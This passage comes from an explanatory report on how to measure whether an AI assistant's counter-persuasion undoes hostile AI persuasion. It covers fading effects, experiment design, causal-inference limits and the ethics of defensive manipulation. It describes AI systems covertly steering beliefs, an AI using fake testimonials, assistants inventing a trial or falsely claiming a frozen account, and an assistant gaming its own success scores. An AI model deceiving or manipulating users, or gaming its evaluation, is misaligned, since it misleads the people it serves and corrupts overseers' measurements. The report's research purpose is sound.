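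They also argued that the combination reduces publication bias. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence leave out cases where little persisted. These biases push the average in opposite directions, but they cancel only if they are about the same size.

Chan and Albarracín estimate the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.28 to 0.50), and say they never meant to suggest that corrections do nothing. The two sides disagree less than it appears from their exchange. Albarracín and one of the critics, Briony Swire-Thompson, both helped write the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, which says that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them.

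### How long AI persuasion lasts

The effects of AI persuasion also fade, though not completely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed political issues with AI models that were trying to persuade them. A month later, 36 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained from participants' first conversation and 42 per cent from their second. The 40 per cent in the worked example is therefore realistic for an attack that nobody counters.

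*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. In September 2026, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after a conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 per cent of its original size. The uncertainty range is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so between 3 per cent and a quarter of the effect may have remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

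If effects shrank by the same proportion every month, an effect with 40 per cent left after one month would have about 0.01 per cent left after ten. These results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then much more slowly, although the two papers used different models and issues. The later rows of the six-month table may therefore be too optimistic.

The ten-month result also shows how easily a late test can make a defence look more effective than it is. A 90 per cent interval for the remaining effect would run from about 0.7 to 3.1 points, so an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points would have come very close to classing this persuasion as neutralised, although nobody had done anything to counter it. The fading also does not reverse any vote cast or money transferred in the meantime.

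### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

A single conversation may be a poor model of an attack by a chatbot someone uses every day. Velez and colleagues tested such a chatbot in an eight-week experiment on universal basic income. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. In the stealth group, it was then instructed to bring up basic income at most once in any relevant conversation.

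The campaign's effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few suitable openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app, but the subject still never came up for 40 per cent of the group. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to steer people unnoticed in ordinary use than of what happens to someone a chatbot tries to persuade every day.

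Opportunity doesn't explain everything, however, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who received at least one of the arguments. The remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing also exaggerates the contrast between the open conversation and the stealth remarks. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the stealth remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiment, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, roughly four times the stealth effect rather than ten times.

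The effect may have faded in the stealth group too. It was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last seven days. But people's own behaviour during the experiment determined who had an opening, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

An earlier test on the same platform gives firmer evidence of how long this kind of influence lasts. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to half of them. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations and were still 0.101 higher three weeks later, so about 60 per cent of the effect remained.

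### Moral judgments after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI influence grew over time. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite poor performance. They discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

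Forty-seven people returned after 14 to 16 days:

| Scenarios | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes were still there two weeks later, but the evidence does not support Teng and colleagues' claim that they had strengthened. The claim is based on larger standardised effects at the follow-up, but the study's direct comparisons of the last two ratings found no significant difference (*p* > 0.999 for strictness and 0.691 for leniency). Between those two occasions, ratings also fell by 0.17 points after the neutral conversations, the same amount as after the arguments for leniency.

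Another weakness of the design is that regression to the mean would look like persuasion, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. The neutral scenarios started near the middle, so they would not show the same drift. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled this out. Even so, the study is too small to establish how much of the effect faded in two weeks. It shows only that some of the effect probably lasted.

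### How long AI defences last

There is less evidence on the later effects of defences. The 2024 experiment in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories found that the effect was still present after two months. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue with people about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and looked for wider effects when a second would-be assassin appeared two months later. Those people had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden.

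A similar follow-up after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk was less encouraging. Among the 872 people who returned, the earlier conversation had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a new mass shooting (an estimated difference of half a point). Belief in general conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the uncertainty range for that estimate was wide, from nearly zero to 6.6 points.

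None of these experiments put people through an attack, then a defence, then a long wait. The 20 per cent figure for the defence in the worked example is an assumption. If AI corrections last longer than AI persuasion, the main long-term risk is overshoot.

### Which groups to follow

All four groups from the basic design have to answer again each time. Suppose that in the worked example, ordinary news lowers everyone's credence by 5 points during the month:

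| Group | Same day | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attack nor defence | 40 | 35 |
| Defence only | 40 | 35 |
| Attack only | 54 | 40.6 |
| Attack and defence | 40 | 37.8 |

The defended users' average rating has dropped from 40 to 37.8, but this does not show lasting success, because it is 2.8 points above the rating of the people whom nobody attacked. Comparing the defended users with that group's rating from a month earlier would hide the attacker's gain.

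The attack-only group raises an ethical problem, because its members have to stay misled until the study ends. *Debriefing works* explains that researchers have a duty to retract misinformation they have given participants, and that they have to debunk the specific claim because a general statement is usually not enough. Costello and colleagues did this within minutes in their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, which protected participants but made it impossible to see how long the attack's effect would have lasted. For a longer study, researchers could use claims that do little harm if someone believes them for a month, such as a false story about an imaginary company. They could also tell people beforehand that some information may be false, though that warning is itself a mild defence.

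### When to ask, and how often

A sensible schedule would test users on the same day, after a week, a month and three months, and on any date when they have to act, such as polling day. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* used a similar approach to test how long protection lasts when it is given before an attack. In one of its experiments, people saw misleading information about climate science immediately, about 10 days or about 30 days after reading a message meant to protect them.

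Surveying the same people repeatedly can change their answers. Each survey repeats the attacker's claim, and people tend to find repeated claims more believable (the *illusory truth effect*). One possible reason, described in *The Trajectory of Truth*, is that people recognise a statement but forget where they met it. A survey question could also make the claim less believable by reminding users of the correction. In the second study of *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), "accuracy reminders" made corrections last longer.

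The control groups would reveal only some of these effects. Only people who saw a correction can be reminded of it, so frequent surveys could make a defence look more durable than it would be in ordinary life. The safest solution is to assign each person at random to a single follow-up date. With 920 people per group, the minimum for a 3-point margin, three later dates would require 11,040 people. If 12 per cent dropped out, as in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study, researchers would have to recruit about 12,500.

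A cheaper option is to survey most people every time and a random subset only at the end. If the subset's final ratings differ from everyone else's, the repeated questions have probably affected the results.

### People who drop out

Drop-out can make a failed defence look successful. Suppose 20 per cent of defended users still rate the claim at 90 after a month, while the rest rate it at 40. The true average is 50. If half of those who still believe the attacker refuse to answer, perhaps because they now distrust researchers, the measured average falls to 45.6. Drop-out has then hidden more than 4 points of the attack's effect, which is more than the 3-point margin.

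Drop-out can bias the comparison even when every group loses the same share of people. For example, the defended group might lose its believers while the unattacked group loses people who are busy. In the Kirk study, Costello and colleagues found some evidence that whether people returned was related both to the conversation they had been assigned and to their belief immediately afterwards.

Researchers can give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who left. If people with a certain starting belief and age had only a 50 per cent chance of returning, each one who returned counts twice. This works only for characteristics that researchers recorded, so it can't correct for something that happened after the last survey, such as a user falling out with their assistant. Researchers should therefore also calculate how extreme the missing answers would have to be to overturn the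 result. In their ten-month follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues used both methods, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders remained.

### Repeated attacks

A real attacker can repeat an attack. Suppose the attack and defence from the worked example recur every month, with the same strengths and rates of fading. The residue is 2.8 points just before the second attack, 4.5 before the third and 5.3 before the fourth, and it eventually levels off at about 5.8. Although each defence exactly cancels that day's attack, the user's belief settles about twice as far from their counterfactual belief as it was after the first month.

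The real figure could be higher or lower, because users may learn to recognise the attack, or the assistant's warnings may become less effective with repetition. Velez and colleagues found no cumulative effect over eight weeks, but people in their stealth group averaged only about three relevant conversations if they were being steered towards basic income, and fewer than two if they were being steered away from it.

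Researchers could test whether a correction still protects users a month later by randomly assigning some of them to a second attack and reminding half of that group of the correction first. The second attack should use the old claim for some people and a new one for others. Reminding users only that a bribery story was false might protect them if they hear that story again, but leave them just as vulnerable to a new false claim.

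## Differences between users and the problem of judging one person

A residue of zero, whether on the day or a month later, is an average across users. Suppose a defence leaves half of its users 10 points closer to the attacker's claim than they would have been without the attack, and the other half 10 points further from it. The average residue is zero, so researchers running a large enough study would conclude that the attack had been neutralised, even though every user's belief is 10 points from where it would have been.

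An assistant that gives everyone the same rebuttal could easily produce this result, by correcting too little in people who trusted the attacker and too much in people who had hardly believed it.

The spread of ratings sometimes reveals the problem. If unattacked users' ratings have a standard deviation of 22 points, and the 10-point errors are unrelated to what people would otherwise have believed, the standard deviation among defended users rises to about 24. A study with 920 people per group would usually detect that increase. But suppose half the users would have been at 40 without the attack and half at 50, and the defence leaves the first half at 50 and the second at 40. The defended and unattacked groups then contain the same mixture of 40s and 50s, so no comparison of their final ratings could reveal the errors.

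### Why nobody observes a counterfactual belief

A person either encounters the attack or doesn't, so researchers can never see both outcomes for the same person at the same time. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways to address it, both of which rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

One way to measure an effect in one person is to compare that person at different times. This requires two assumptions, which Holland calls temporal stability (the response doesn't depend on when it is measured) and causal transience (earlier exposure doesn't affect later responses). Both are reasonable for a light switch, but beliefs don't satisfy either very well, because the news changes between ratings and a person who has heard a lie can't go back to not having heard it. Researchers could instead compare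 two people who seem alike, but then they must assume that both would have responded in the same way.

The other way is to estimate the average effect in randomly assigned groups instead of the effect on one person, as the four-group experiment does. That average applies to each person only if the attack and the defence affect everyone equally. Holland warns that if the effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

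So for the participant who went from 49 to 99 to 10 on chemtrails, no experiment could have established what the rating would have been without the attack.

### What experiments can still show

Researchers can compare whole distributions instead of averages. In the first conspiracy experiment, the two AIs had similar average effects, but Costello and colleagues found that 16 per cent of people whose AI argued against the theory moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7 per cent of those whose AI argued for the theory. The AI promoting conspiracies produced small changes more often. Anyone testing a defence could count large errors in the same way, but matching distributions don't prove that each person is back where they should be, as the example of the 40s and 50s shows.

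Researchers can also put limits on how many people a defence has failed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) examines how many people a treatment with no average effect could have harmed. If half of a website's users click a button under the old design and half under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. Except in special cases, even unlimited data can't determine which happened, but they do rule out some answers.

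Suppose 60 per cent of unattacked users reject a false claim, and so do 60 per cent of users who had both the attack and the defence. Call a user *converted* if they accept the claim now but would have rejected it without the attack. Only people who accept it now can be converts, so the share is at most 40 per cent. It might also be zero. Knowing more about the users narrows this range:

| Users | Reject the claim: neither attack nor defence | Reject the claim: both | Possible share converted |
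|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 60% | 0–40% |
| The half who doubted it beforehand | 95% | 85% | 10–15% |
| The half who believed it beforehand | 25% | 35% | 0–25% |

Averaging the last two rows gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent for all users. The overall figures were compatible with a perfect defence, but the separate figures show that at least one user in twenty is a convert.

Similar limits exist for ratings from 0 to 100, and *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the tightest ones that a randomised trial can support. Let *F*₀(*y*) be the share of unattacked users who rate the claim at *y* or below, and *F*₁(*y*) the same share among users who had the attack and the defence. For smoothly spread ratings, the share left at least δ points towards the attacker is no more than

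1 − max[*F*₁(*y* + δ) − *F*₀(*y*)],

where the maximum is over all values of *y*.

If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, with a standard deviation of 22, up to 82 per cent of users could be 10 points or more on the attacker's side. To keep the average at zero, the remaining 18 per cent would have to be about 45 points too low, which is hard to believe, but the final ratings alone don't rule it out. If researchers knew enough about people, such as their prior beliefs, to predict their unattacked ratings to within a standard deviation of 5, and the defended ratings varied no more than that, the limit would drop to 32 per cent.

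### Which users move furthest

A third option is to estimate effects separately for different kinds of people. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and used a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict larger or smaller effects. They estimated the swing, which is the difference between where a person would end up after talking to the AI arguing for the theory and after talking to the AI arguing against it. The swing averaged 39.1 points among the quarter of people easiest to move and 17.5 among the quarter hardest to move.

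Attitudes to AI predicted the swing best. The swing was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI, and 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in how often people used it. More educated people had a slightly smaller swing. Age, religion and political views had no reliable association with it. The swing also differed by topic. It was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, a secret American air base.

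A large swing doesn't necessarily mean that someone is easy to deceive. The experiments had no untreated group, so the swing combines movement towards the theory with movement away from it. A person with a swing of 39 might rise 30 points after the attack and fall 9 after the opposing argument, or rise 9 and fall 30. The 39.1 figure is also an average, so some people in that quarter may hardly move at all.

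Researchers should test the residue separately among people who trust AI a great deal and people who don't, because a defence could pass overall by overcorrecting wary users and undercorrecting trusting ones. Testing four such groups, each with a margin of 3 points and the assumptions used earlier, takes at least 3,680 people in each arm of the experiment instead of 920. A difference between subgroups shows that the effect isn't the same for everyone, but even if the subgroups match, people may still differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

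### Using people as their own controls

Comparing a person's beliefs on topics the AI did and didn't try to influence controls for many differences between people, such as how trusting they are. Teng and colleagues did this in their study of moral judgments, mixing persuasive and neutral conversations in random order. To test a defence, researchers could give each person a set of similar false claims, argue for some, argue for others and then correct them, and leave the rest alone.

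The topics have to be comparable for the person being tested, and similar average ratings don't guarantee this. Teng and colleagues chose their eight scenarios from 80 that a separate group of 42 people had rated for immorality on a nine-point scale. The chosen eight all had average ratings between 4.57 and 4.90, but the standard deviation of individual ratings for each scenario was between 2.0 and 2.8 points. One person may therefore be outraged by a judge who hears a friend's case and indifferent to a teammate who passes only to friends, while another feels the opposite. Assigning topics to conditions at random for each person stops such differences from biasing the average, but they still add noise to each individual's result.

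This design also assumes that an attack on one topic does not change the user's beliefs about others. Suppose that after an attack and a defence, the user is still 5 points too suspicious of one company, and the attack has also made them 5 points more suspicious of a second company that nobody mentioned. Because the second belief serves as the control, subtracting its shift from the first makes the residue appear to be zero.

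The evidence on such spillover is mixed. In the conspiracy experiments, talking about one theory shifted belief in others. But *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) reports survey experiments in which changing one political attitude did not necessarily change related ones, even among people whose opinions normally go together. Researchers therefore can't assume there is no spillover, and should include some people who face no attack on any topic.

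Another approach is to compare a person's ratings with ones they gave before the attack. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) had participants judge 20 moral dilemmas on their own, discuss them a week later with one of two AI models programmed to reason differently about morality, and judge them alone again two weeks after that. The conversation couldn't have affected the first set of judgments, but one set can't show whether people were already changing their minds.

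Several earlier ratings can help estimate what a user's rating would have been without the attack. If a user rated a claim at 42, 38, 41 and 39 in the weeks before an attack, 40 is a sensible guess for the following week, and a rating of 52 after the defence looks like a remaining effect of the attack. If the earlier ratings were 25, 31, 38 and 44, a rating of 52 roughly continues the existing trend. Both comparisons depend on the earlier pattern continuing in the absence of an attack, and a major news story on the same day could change that pattern.

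### Predicting how far someone will move

With enough data, a model might estimate the missing counterfactual belief. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of prediction in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In their study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice while it pursued a hidden harmful aim, a hidden helpful one or none. Four language models then read each transcript and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second rating.

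Correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The models' predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average, and their root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 20 to 22 points. Always predicting the average change, without reading the transcript, would have given a root-mean-square error of about 22, the standard deviation of the actual changes. The transcripts clearly contain some information, but these models extracted little of practical use for judging one user. Most were older systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and current ones may do better.

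Some of the models also erred consistently in one direction. Without personal information about participants, Llama overestimated the change by 2.8 points on average. Averaging over a large group would not remove this error, which is nearly as large as a 3-point margin.

The models predicted what people would say after a conversation that took place, but judging a defence requires predicting what they would have said without that conversation. Researchers would therefore have to train or test the models on people who were not exposed to an attack. Even then, the models would only estimate what usually happens to similar people.

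Reading the transcript for signs of manipulation is no substitute for measuring how much the user's beliefs changed. Shen and colleagues tried nine scores from existing tools that detect manipulation or rate persuasive language. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with the size of belief change, and it was just 0.14.

The largest collections of conversations may lack the data such a model needs. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each talked to the same AI about the same topic once a week for four weeks. They suggest using the data to forecast persuasion. But participants never rated a specific belief beforehand. After each chat, they said how far it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. The study also had no untreated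 group. A model trained on these answers would learn to predict how much people *think* an AI has influenced them.

### How large one user's change must be

Even someone whose belief hasn't changed at all will seldom give exactly the same rating twice. Psychotherapists have the same problem when a patient's questionnaire score improves, and a common solution is the *reliable change index*, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax developed. As *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) explains, it starts from how much two scores would differ if nothing had really changed:

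SE = SD × √2 × √(1 − *r*).

SD is the standard deviation of people's scores, and *r* is the reliability of the measure. One way to estimate reliability is to have people answer twice and correlate their answers. The index is the person's change divided by SE. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, gives the usual rule that a change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96, because measurement error alone would produce a change that large only about 5 per cent of the time.

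With a standard deviation of 20 points and a test-retest reliability of 0.8, SE is 20 × 1.414 × 0.447, or 12.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 25 points. Better measures lower it, but not by as much as one might hope:

| Reliability | Change needed to stand out |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 points |
| 0.8 | 25 points |
| 0.9 | 18 points |
| 0.95 | 12 points |

The attack in the first conspiracy experiment moved people by about 14 points on average. If an attack moves a user by exactly that much, the user's two ratings have only about a one-in-five chance of differing by more than 25 points in the attacker's direction. The rule would therefore miss about four in five such users. It would also wrongly flag about 50,000 out of a million unchanged users who rated a claim twice.

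The chemtrails participant passes easily, with a rise of 50 points, a fall of 89 and a final rating 39 below the first. This person's ratings almost certainly changed by more than ordinary noise. The index doesn't show why they changed, or whether the last 39 points were overshoot.

Treating a change below 25 points as proof of recovery makes the serious mistake of reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". To show that one user is within 3 points of an earlier belief, an assistant would need to average at least 49 ratings from before the attack and 49 from after the defence, even if the two averages were identical. This assumes that the errors in the ratings are independent, which is unrealistic because people remember their previous answers.

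Using people as their own controls is subject to the same noise. If a person rates four attacked claims and four unattacked ones before and after, the estimated effect for that person is still uncertain by about 17 points either way. Such designs are good for studying groups but are seldom precise enough to judge one person.

The interval between the two ratings used to estimate reliability also matters. *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, a guide to the method, points out that test-retest reliability reflects real changes as well as measurement error. If researchers estimate it over a month in which people's beliefs shift naturally, the threshold allows for a typical month of such shifts, but not for an unusual month, such as the one before an election, or for news that moves everyone the same way.

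### An assistant in everyday use

Outside an experiment, an assistant must judge one user with no control group and often no rating from before the attack. It may discover the hostile chatbot only after the user has been talking to that chatbot for weeks.

Asking users how much the chatbot changed their minds is unreliable, because people answer such questions badly. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) told Americans that a Republican state legislator had been accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87 per cent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support the legislator, while most Republicans said it made no difference. A randomised comparison found that the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats' average support but lowered Republicans' by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. Many people had apparently used the question to say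 whether they liked the legislator.

Graham and Coppock recommend a different pair of questions. People first give their current opinion, then say what it would have been if they had never heard the information. In the same example, this gave a fall of 0.5 points for Democrats and 1.1 for Republicans. These estimates were much closer to the truth, though still wrong by about half a point for one party and nearly a full point for the other. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* lists four corrections to the paper and says that none changes its conclusions.

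An assistant could therefore ask, "What would you think of this fund if you had never talked to that chatbot?" The answer shows what the user believes about the attack's effect, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure that effect. People tend to remember their past attitudes as more similar to their present ones than they actually were, so users may underestimate how far an attack has moved them. They may also not notice when a chatbot is persuasive. Participants in the moral-judgment study found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that chatted about neutral subjects.

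The assistant's maker can supply some of the missing comparison by running controlled experiments in which volunteers are exposed to false claims that do little harm. These would measure how much of the claims' influence usually remains after the assistant's defence in different kinds of people. The maker could also randomly assign consenting users to one of two reasonable defences. That would show which works better on average without leaving anyone undefended.

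### Who should do the scoring

An assistant that measures its own success, or at least its maker, has an incentive to find success. The assistant can choose when to ask, and it can word the question to encourage a low rating, as in "Now that you know the letter was a forgery, how likely is it that the mayor is corrupt?" Even if nobody intends it, training the assistant to get good scores may teach it to produce low ratings at the moment of measurement without helping anyone reason better.

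Independent scoring removes part of the problem. Someone other than the maker should set the questions in advance and collect the answers without the assistant present. When users explain their beliefs in their own words, the scorer should see the explanations in random order, without knowing which came before the defence.

Costello and colleagues used blind scoring in the conspiracy experiments. They had five AI models from different developers score how strongly participants' mock social media posts supported a theory, without telling the models which treatment each participant had received, and took the median score. The models' scores were closely correlated, averaging 0.92 between pairs. The median score had a lower correlation, 0.77, with the scores of a human who coded 150 posts.

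The researchers had chosen those posts to stress-test the scoring, so agreement on ordinary posts may be better. But the gap suggests that five models can share the same mistakes. An outside scorer should check a sample by hand, especially if the assistant and the scoring models learnt from similar data. Neither a blind scorer nor the assistant can observe what the user would otherwise have believed.

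### Stating a probability

Given this uncertainty, an assistant should tell a user how likely it is that some of the attack's effect remains, instead of announcing that the attack has been undone. It can estimate that likelihood by combining what experiments show about similar people with what it knows about this user.

Suppose experiments suggest that after this kind of attack and defence, the residue averages 3 points and varies between people with a standard deviation of 8. The user's rating is now 15 points higher than before the attack, nothing else seems to have happened in between, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 12.6. The standard calculation weights each figure by one over its variance:

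(3/8² + 15/12.6²) ÷ (1/8² + 1/12.6²) ≈ 6.4 points.

The estimate is nearer to 3 than to 15 because the two ratings are very noisy. Its standard deviation is 6.8. Some of the effect has probably survived, with roughly a 70 per cent chance that more than 3 points remain, a 22 per cent chance that the user is within 3 points of their counterfactual belief, and an 8 per cent chance that they have overshot it by more than 3 points.

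The standard deviation of 8 is the weakest number here, because experiments can't measure exactly how much individual effects vary, for the same reason that they can only put limits on the share of converts. The assistant should therefore try other values. If the standard deviation were 4, the chance of a residue above 3 points would be 61 per cent, and if it were 15, 77 per cent. The advice to the user would be much the same.

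Nobody can check such a probability for a single user, because nobody can observe what that user would have believed without the attack. Researchers can test part of the method on people who weren't attacked. They can hide these people's final ratings from the assistant, have it forecast them, and check whether the forecasts are calibrated. If the assistant can't forecast these people's beliefs, researchers have no good reason to trust its estimate of what an attacked user would have believed.

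### The privacy cost of tracking beliefs

Better estimates require better records. An assistant that regularly asked users what they thought about vaccines, immigration and their bank would have ratings from before an attack to compare with later ones. But its maker would also have a dated history of each person's political, religious and medical opinions, including which arguments had changed their mind. That history would be close to ideal for persuading those users, and a thief, a new owner or the maker's advertising department could use it to do so.

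Some kinds of personal information are more useful than others. When Shen and colleagues gave their four models participants' demographic details and personality scores, only one improved much, from a correlation of 0.38 to 0.42, and the best model got very slightly worse. All four already had the participant's first rating of the belief in question, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform without it. Still, the results give little reason to build a personality profile of everyone an assistant is meant to protect.

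A more modest system would record ratings only for a few subjects the user had chosen, such as their savings or an approaching election. It would keep the ratings on the user's device and delete them after a fixed period. Anyone studying the defence across many users could receive group averages without the individual histories. However, if an attack targeted any other subject, the assistant would have no earlier rating and would have to ask the user what they would otherwise have thought.

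## What to do when the tests of success disagree

An assistant with a perfect record of a user's past beliefs would still need to know which belief to aim for. Often all five standards give the same answer. If a user falls for an invented scandal, sees proof that it was invented and goes back to their old opinion, the defence has worked by any of them. These four cases are harder:

- **Remedy:** A user is 60 per cent sure that a herbal remedy lowers blood pressure, which it doesn't. An AI selling the remedy raises this to 90 with fake testimonials. The user's assistant could cite real trials but invents a more dramatic one, and the user drops to 5.
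- **Savings:** A user is 95 per cent sure that the government insures their savings. It does, but the user's only evidence is a friend's remark. An AI promoting a rival product lowers this to 40 with false stories about failed banks. The assistant rebuts the stories. The user leaves the money where it is but stays at 70, intending to look up the rules.
- **Carbon tax:** An AI working for an oil company turns a user against a carbon tax by making them angry at the people who would benefit. The assistant corrects the false figures and explains what the AI was doing. The user still opposes the tax and argues well for that view.
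- **Distrust:** An AI raises a user's credence in a false bribery story from 20 to 70, and the assistant brings it back to exactly 20. But the user now thinks everyone lies, and ignores a genuine fraud warning from their bank.

Assuming that nothing else would have changed these users' minds, the verdicts are:

| Case | Attacker stopped | Counterfactual belief restored | Endorsed on reflection | Confidence fits the evidence | Reasoning restored |
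|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Yes | No, 55 points too low | Yes | Yes, but for an invented reason | Disputed |
| Savings | Yes | No, 25 points too low | No | Fits the user's own evidence, but less accurate than before | Yes |
| Carbon tax | No | No | Yes, unless the attack produced the endorsement | No verdict on values | Probably |
| Distrust | Yes, if the aim was belief in the story | Yes, for this claim | Yes, for this claim | Yes, for this claim | No |

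The remedy user would resent the lie but still endorse the 5, because the real trials would lead them to a low rating anyway. Their reasoning is disputed because they drew a sensible conclusion from a trial that never happened. The savings user would not endorse 70 after reading the rules, because they would then be almost certain.

### When the assistant has to stop

The choice of standard matters ethically because it determines when the assistant must stop trying to change the user's mind. In the remedy case, an assistant restoring the counterfactual belief would stop at 60, while one aiming for accuracy would continue until the user was close to 0. Anything the assistant does past the stopping point is ordinary persuasion rather than defence, carried out by a company-controlled system that the user trusts.

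Philosophers have asked a similar question about how much force people may use in self-defence. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan distinguishes two limits. *Proportionality* compares a defence with doing nothing. If killing the pincher is the only way to avoid a vicious pinch, you have to put up with the pinch. *Necessity* compares a defence with other ways of preventing the same harm.

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, judges whether a defensive method is necessary by comparing the options in pairs and asking whether the extra harm of one is justified by the extra protection it gives. Suppose shooting an attacker gives you a 90 per cent chance of survival, and disarming them, which would break a rib, gives you 50 per cent. Always requiring the least harmful method that could work is too simple, because you would have to settle for the 50 per cent chance. But if you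 could always choose the method with the best odds, you could kill the attacker even when disarming them offered 85 per cent.

An assistant can use the same comparison. Suppose an attack has added 15 points to a user's credence. A one-line warning would leave 9 of them, a five-minute rebuttal with sources would leave 3, and another half hour of argument would leave 1. The rebuttal is probably worth the time for any user. The extra half hour removes only 2 more points, which might be worth it before the user signs over a house but not before they choose a restaurant. The assistant should stop when the next step would be worse for the user than the remaining effect is likely to be.

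Lazar judges whether defensive force is necessary by the evidence a reasonable defender would have. Someone who shoots an attacker without knowing that a hidden button would raise a barrier has not used unnecessary force. This is the only workable standard for an assistant, since nobody can observe what the user would have believed without the hostile persuasion. An assistant acts improperly if it keeps arguing after it estimates that none of the persuasion's effect remains, but not if it overshoots by 5 points because its best estimate was wrong.

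In self-defence, most of the force falls on the attacker, who has given up some protection by attacking, but an assistant countering hostile persuasion acts on the victim's mind. McMahan holds that harming people who have done nothing to lose their rights is justifiable only if it prevents a substantially greater harm. An assistant may therefore do much less to its user than the user could do to a mugger.

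### Using manipulation against manipulation

Suppose a user is about to send £40,000 to a fraudster. An honest warning has a 60 per cent chance of stopping them, and falsely telling them that the bank has frozen their account has a 90 per cent chance. The lie is easily proportionate, because it is a small wrong compared with losing £40,000. It might also be necessary if these were the only options, since raising the chance of stopping the payment by 30 percentage points would save an extra £12,000 on average.

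There is usually another option, such as holding the payment for an hour while the user rings a relative. If that works about as well as the lie, the lie is unnecessary. A company can't make the lie necessary by failing to build the delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who destroys his own Taser, leaving himself only a gun. Killing the attacker with it probably fails the necessity test, although philosophers dispute whether that makes it wrong.

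When a false belief poses no emergency, honest methods seem to work about as well as dishonest ones. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, found that an AI substantially reduced conspiracy beliefs even when it was told to inform people rather than persuade them. Larger reductions were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracies, an AI arguing against the theories lowered belief by about 11 points when it had to be accurate and by 12 to 13 when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Requiring accuracy may still weaken the effect, but a point or two would rarely justify lying to a user.

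An honest defence can also be more intrusive than necessary. Wachowiak and colleagues do not yet know whether their warden influenced people through its specific advice, through its alerts regardless of content, or by its mere presence. If the alerts alone are enough, the warden does not have to tell users what to decide.

The best defence of fighting manipulation with manipulation is Wilkinson's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* A Californian advertisement showed men's cigarettes wilting as a beautiful woman approached, to suggest that smoking causes impotence. It played on fear and exaggerated the risk, but tobacco companies had spent years presenting smoking as manly. Wilkinson argues that such a campaign can work in two ways. It may free people from the tobacco companies' manipulation by making them think or putting them on their guard, which Wilkinson calls *de-manipulation*.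 Or it may replace one manipulation with another, leaving people healthier but no freer. Wilkinson accepts replacement only if de-manipulation is not possible, the methods are no worse than the opponent's and the result is better overall.

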